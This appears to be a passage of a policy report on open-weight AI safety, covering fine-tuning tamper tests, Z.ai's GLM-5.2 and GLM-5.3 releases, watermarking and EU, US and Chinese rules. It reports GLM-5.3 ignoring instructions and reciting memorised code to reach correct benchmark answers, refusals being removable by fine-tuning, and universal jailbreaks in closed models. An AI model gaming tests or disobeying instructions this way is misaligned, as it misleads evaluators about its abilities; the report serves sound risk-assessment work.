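Even the first row overstates what developers did. Alibaba and Google gave the subject one to three sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, while IBM gave it a whole section for Granite 3.3. Some of the six also described data for later safety training, which is easier to undo than removing dangerous material from the first round of training. DeepSeek mentioned none of the five safeguards for R1, and neither did Z.ai for GLM-4.5. Among developers of image and video generators that people commonly use for deepfakes, only those behind FLUX and Wan2.x reported choosing training data with safety in mind.

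Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. A company may run a test and keep the result private, which neither survey could detect. Choosing models by downloads can also include popular ones that are small and far behind the frontier. One of the ten, Llada-8B, has only 8 billion parameters, and a seven-figure fine-tuning study of it would be a poor use of money. The lack of any mention is more worrying for DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier when it came out.

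The survey also predates the staged releases of 2026, in which Moonshot, Mistral and Z.ai each launched a hosted model some time before publishing its weights. A repeat of the survey would probably find more staged releases, but not necessarily more fine-tuning tests.

Several developers publish a separate filter alongside their models. Alibaba has Qwen3Guard, IBM has Granite Guardian and Nvidia has NemoGuard. These filters mainly help businesses that want their chatbots to avoid inappropriate output.

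Casper and colleagues think private companies have little incentive to do more. A developer pays for a fine-tuning test, but the benefit goes mostly to other people. Publishing the result is also risky, because people may demand that the developer withhold the model if it scores high, or complain that the test was too weak if it scores low. Critics made the latter complaint about OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, although OpenAI had disclosed far more than its competitors. Outsiders can do some of the testing, but Casper and colleagues note that some major developers do not reliably promise legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith.

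### Z.ai's two releases

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and those of its successor, GLM-5.3, in August, and it handled the two releases differently.

GLM-5.2's developer published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, although the developer co-wrote a general risk framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI the same year. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and on biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and found it only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, so that part of the comparison is incomplete.

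The security firm Irregular gave a more cautious assessment of GLM-5.2's hacking ability. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests in which the model had to carry an attack through many dependent steps. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to build on it, and it finished no scenario. Irregular found it roughly comparable to three slightly older closed models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable. AISI also found GLM-5.2 further behind on complete attacks than on separate tasks, so the two evaluations do not contradict each other.

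Neither evaluation shows what further training could add. Removing refusals should change little in a model that refuses nothing, so SaferAI's results are probably close to what a helpful-only version would score, though specialist training could still raise them. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 withstood prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Testers with only API access often cannot train a model.

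Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation and that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on use.

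Outside tests of the released model suggest that the two weeks did little to strengthen its safeguards. Irregular ran the official weights through 13 attack scenarios. The model refused no task and completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a closed model from OpenAI, completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, different assessment. Anthropic also made a copy of GLM-5.3 with weaker refusals, and Kumari reports that it still performed most normal tasks.

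This is roughly what one should expect, since no developer can build durable safeguards into a finished model in a fortnight. The interval could have been more useful for repairing software, but it was short for that too. One of the flaws that GLM-5.3 used in Epoch AI's Firefox attacks stayed unpatched until 27 October, about two months after the weights came out.

Irregular also found a problem in its work on GLM-5.3 that would affect any test before release. In a separate exercise, the model had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Code it remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the reviewers examined, sometimes by giving it an early clue and sometimes only by confirming what it had already found. A model that has memorised the original program can spot the planted change by comparison, which is much easier than finding a flaw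 in unfamiliar code. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the memorised code is stored in the model's weights.

Irregular told the model not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. A tester who checks only the answers would overestimate the model's skill at finding flaws and miss its failure to follow instructions. Fine-tuning makes this recall harder to control because the extra training data may include more of the same public code. Developers that rely on such tests need to run them on private programs, just as OpenAI needed unpublished laboratory procedures for gpt-oss.

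### What the guidelines ask for

Seger and colleagues recommended both fine-tuning tests and staged release in 2023. That same year, the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and civil-society groups, published deployment guidance for developers of frontier models. It advised them to start with staged rollouts and restricted access, and to consider open availability once they were confident in how they managed the risks.

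Later guides make broadly similar recommendations. Casper and colleagues compared four of them, including one from the Partnership on AI in 2024 and a 2025 post by UK AISI. Three of the four cover tampering tests and staged deployment at least in part. The fourth, by François and colleagues, discusses training data and training methods but not tampering tests or staging. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also asks developers to assess the risk of misuse before deployment in its draft guidance, AI 800-1, and notes that they can do little to reverse the publication of weights.

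The guides are much vaguer about how long a stage should last or which result should stop a release. In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, repeats Solaiman's estimate that research on social effects takes from several weeks to years, but the hosted stages of 2026 lasted 11 to 23 days. NTIA also describes licences that forbid harmful uses, and concedes that they can be hard to enforce.

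*Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes replacing the choice between open and closed with degrees of openness based on a risk assessment. It found no release standards that developers commonly follow. Besides its recommendations for developers, it recommends that governments regulate how people use models and invest in society's ability to withstand misuse. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly argues for "clear thresholds for open release" and warns that a single serious misuse could end openness.

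A maximum allowed score would make it harder for a developer to decide after seeing the scores that they are acceptable. But if the standard did not also specify the fine-tuning, a developer could pass by training its test version badly. The standard would have to set a minimum effort by specifying what data the testers must try, how much computing they must use, and how they must show that the training did not damage the model.

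Some guides also recommend that developers make their models traceable. This could help investigators find the source of a model behind a fraud or a hacking tool, though it doesn't prevent misuse. Part of the work has to happen before publication, when a developer can hide a pattern in the weights, called a watermark, that identifies the model or a particular copy of it. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after people fine-tune a model, compress it or merge it with another. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other, but mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons.

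### European law

Most of the relevant laws require developers to assess risk but leave it to interpretation whether they must also test what others could turn the model into.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) explains. The Act calls these models "with systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Their providers must test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, unless their models have systemic risk. It does not explicitly require providers to fine-tune a model for harm as a test before publishing it.

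Computing power is a rough guide to danger, and gpt-oss-120b shows the problem. Its 2.1 million hours on H100 chips come to about 7.6 billion chip-seconds. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 calculations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, which gives:

7.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds × 10^15 calculations per second = 7.6 × 10^24 calculations

Chips run well below their maximum speed in real training runs, so the open-weight model with the most thorough published fine-tuning test was probably below the European training-compute threshold. The European Commission can still place a model below that threshold in the class it defines for other reasons.

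The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply. Commission guidance limits the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. The chapter comes closer than the Act to requiring a test of modified versions. It asks signatories to elicit a model's dangerous abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and lists fine-tuning as one way to do so. It also asks for safeguards that withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and ties this to how the developer plans to release the model.

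A signatory that released a powerful model's weights after testing only the version trained to refuse harmful requests would have trouble defending that under the chapter. But the chapter does not require a full study like OpenAI's, and it leaves much room for argument about how capable a realistic attacker is. Developers can also decline to sign. OpenAI and Mistral signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that refuses must still obey the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

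The original developer's assessment matters more because European law puts few duties on those who modify a model later. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as a new provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Harmful fine-tuning can take far less. In Maiwald and colleagues' study of protein models, restoring the missing ability took under half a percent of the original computing power. Criminal law still applies to what people do with a modified model, but when changes stay below that threshold, only the original developer has a duty under the EU AI Act to evaluate the model.

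The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has proposed using two triggers, one based on capability and the other on safety benchmarks, to decide which models need the most expensive evaluation. The proposal covers the code's four main risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would save money on evaluating weak models. However, a good safety benchmark result should not exempt a capable open-weight model from further testing, because many of these benchmarks measure refusals, which fine-tuning can remove.

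### American and Chinese rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure, and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the assessment when they deploy a new model. Deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing a model's weights counts as deployment.

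The law does not require these developers to test a fine-tuned version. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required them to explain how their tests covered the risks of later modifications, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Smaller companies that pass the computing threshold must publish basic information about a model but need not publish a summary of catastrophic risks. A start-up could therefore release the world's strongest open model under lighter requirements than a large company faces for a weaker one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach to California's law.

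In 2026, the White House set up a voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risk. Little is public about it, but MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. This would exempt American models from companies such as Meta and Reflection, he notes, as well as the Chinese models that many US firms use.

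The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can correct an open model after release. The government would have less influence over foreign developers, but it could still learn something in time, as it did with Kimi K3.

Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing human control over AI.

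Even if a law required the right tests, regulators would still depend on what developers told them. A company might say that it had removed all hazardous biology from its training data, and an inspector could not easily check this from the finished weights. Researchers are working on cryptographic proofs that a developer trained a model in a particular way, for example without certain documents. Casper and colleagues say such proofs still require far too much computation for runs with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of data. For now, regulators would have to inspect the company's records or repeat some of its tests.

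### The dispute over restricting open weights

US political debate in the summer of 2026 was mostly about whether to restrict open weights, and much less about how to test them. In July, technology companies argued in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter hosted by Nvidia, that relying only on closed models creates a few single points of failure, while public weights let more people find weaknesses and build protections. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that US rules penalising open models would leave other countries to lead in them.

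The letter is right that closed models' safeguards fail too, though their developers can at least patch them. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replies that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos thinks this overstates the case, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Delangue's argument is stronger for software that its maker can update quickly, such as a browser.

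Closed laboratories have also become more outspoken about open weights. Anthropic used to complain mainly about theft of its intellectual property, but now says safety is its main concern about open weights. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with hacking capabilities at or near the state of the art. OpenAI has published open weights itself, so it does not object to all open releases.

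Someone can agree both with Nvidia that the country should not depend solely on closed models and with Papadatos that a few models are too dangerous to publish. The harder disagreement is about what withholding those models achieves when competitors abroad may publish theirs.

Foreign competition is a much better argument against bans than against tests. A helpful-only test is cheap, it doesn't prevent anyone from publishing, and its results help defenders even when a rival's model comes out first. Whether a rule "penalises" open models depends largely on its cost. A duty to run a study like OpenAI's on every small model would drive out the developers the letter is meant to protect. Governments could avoid this by asking every developer for a helpful-only test and reserving the more expensive study for models that are near a capability threshold or clearly more capable than those already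 public.
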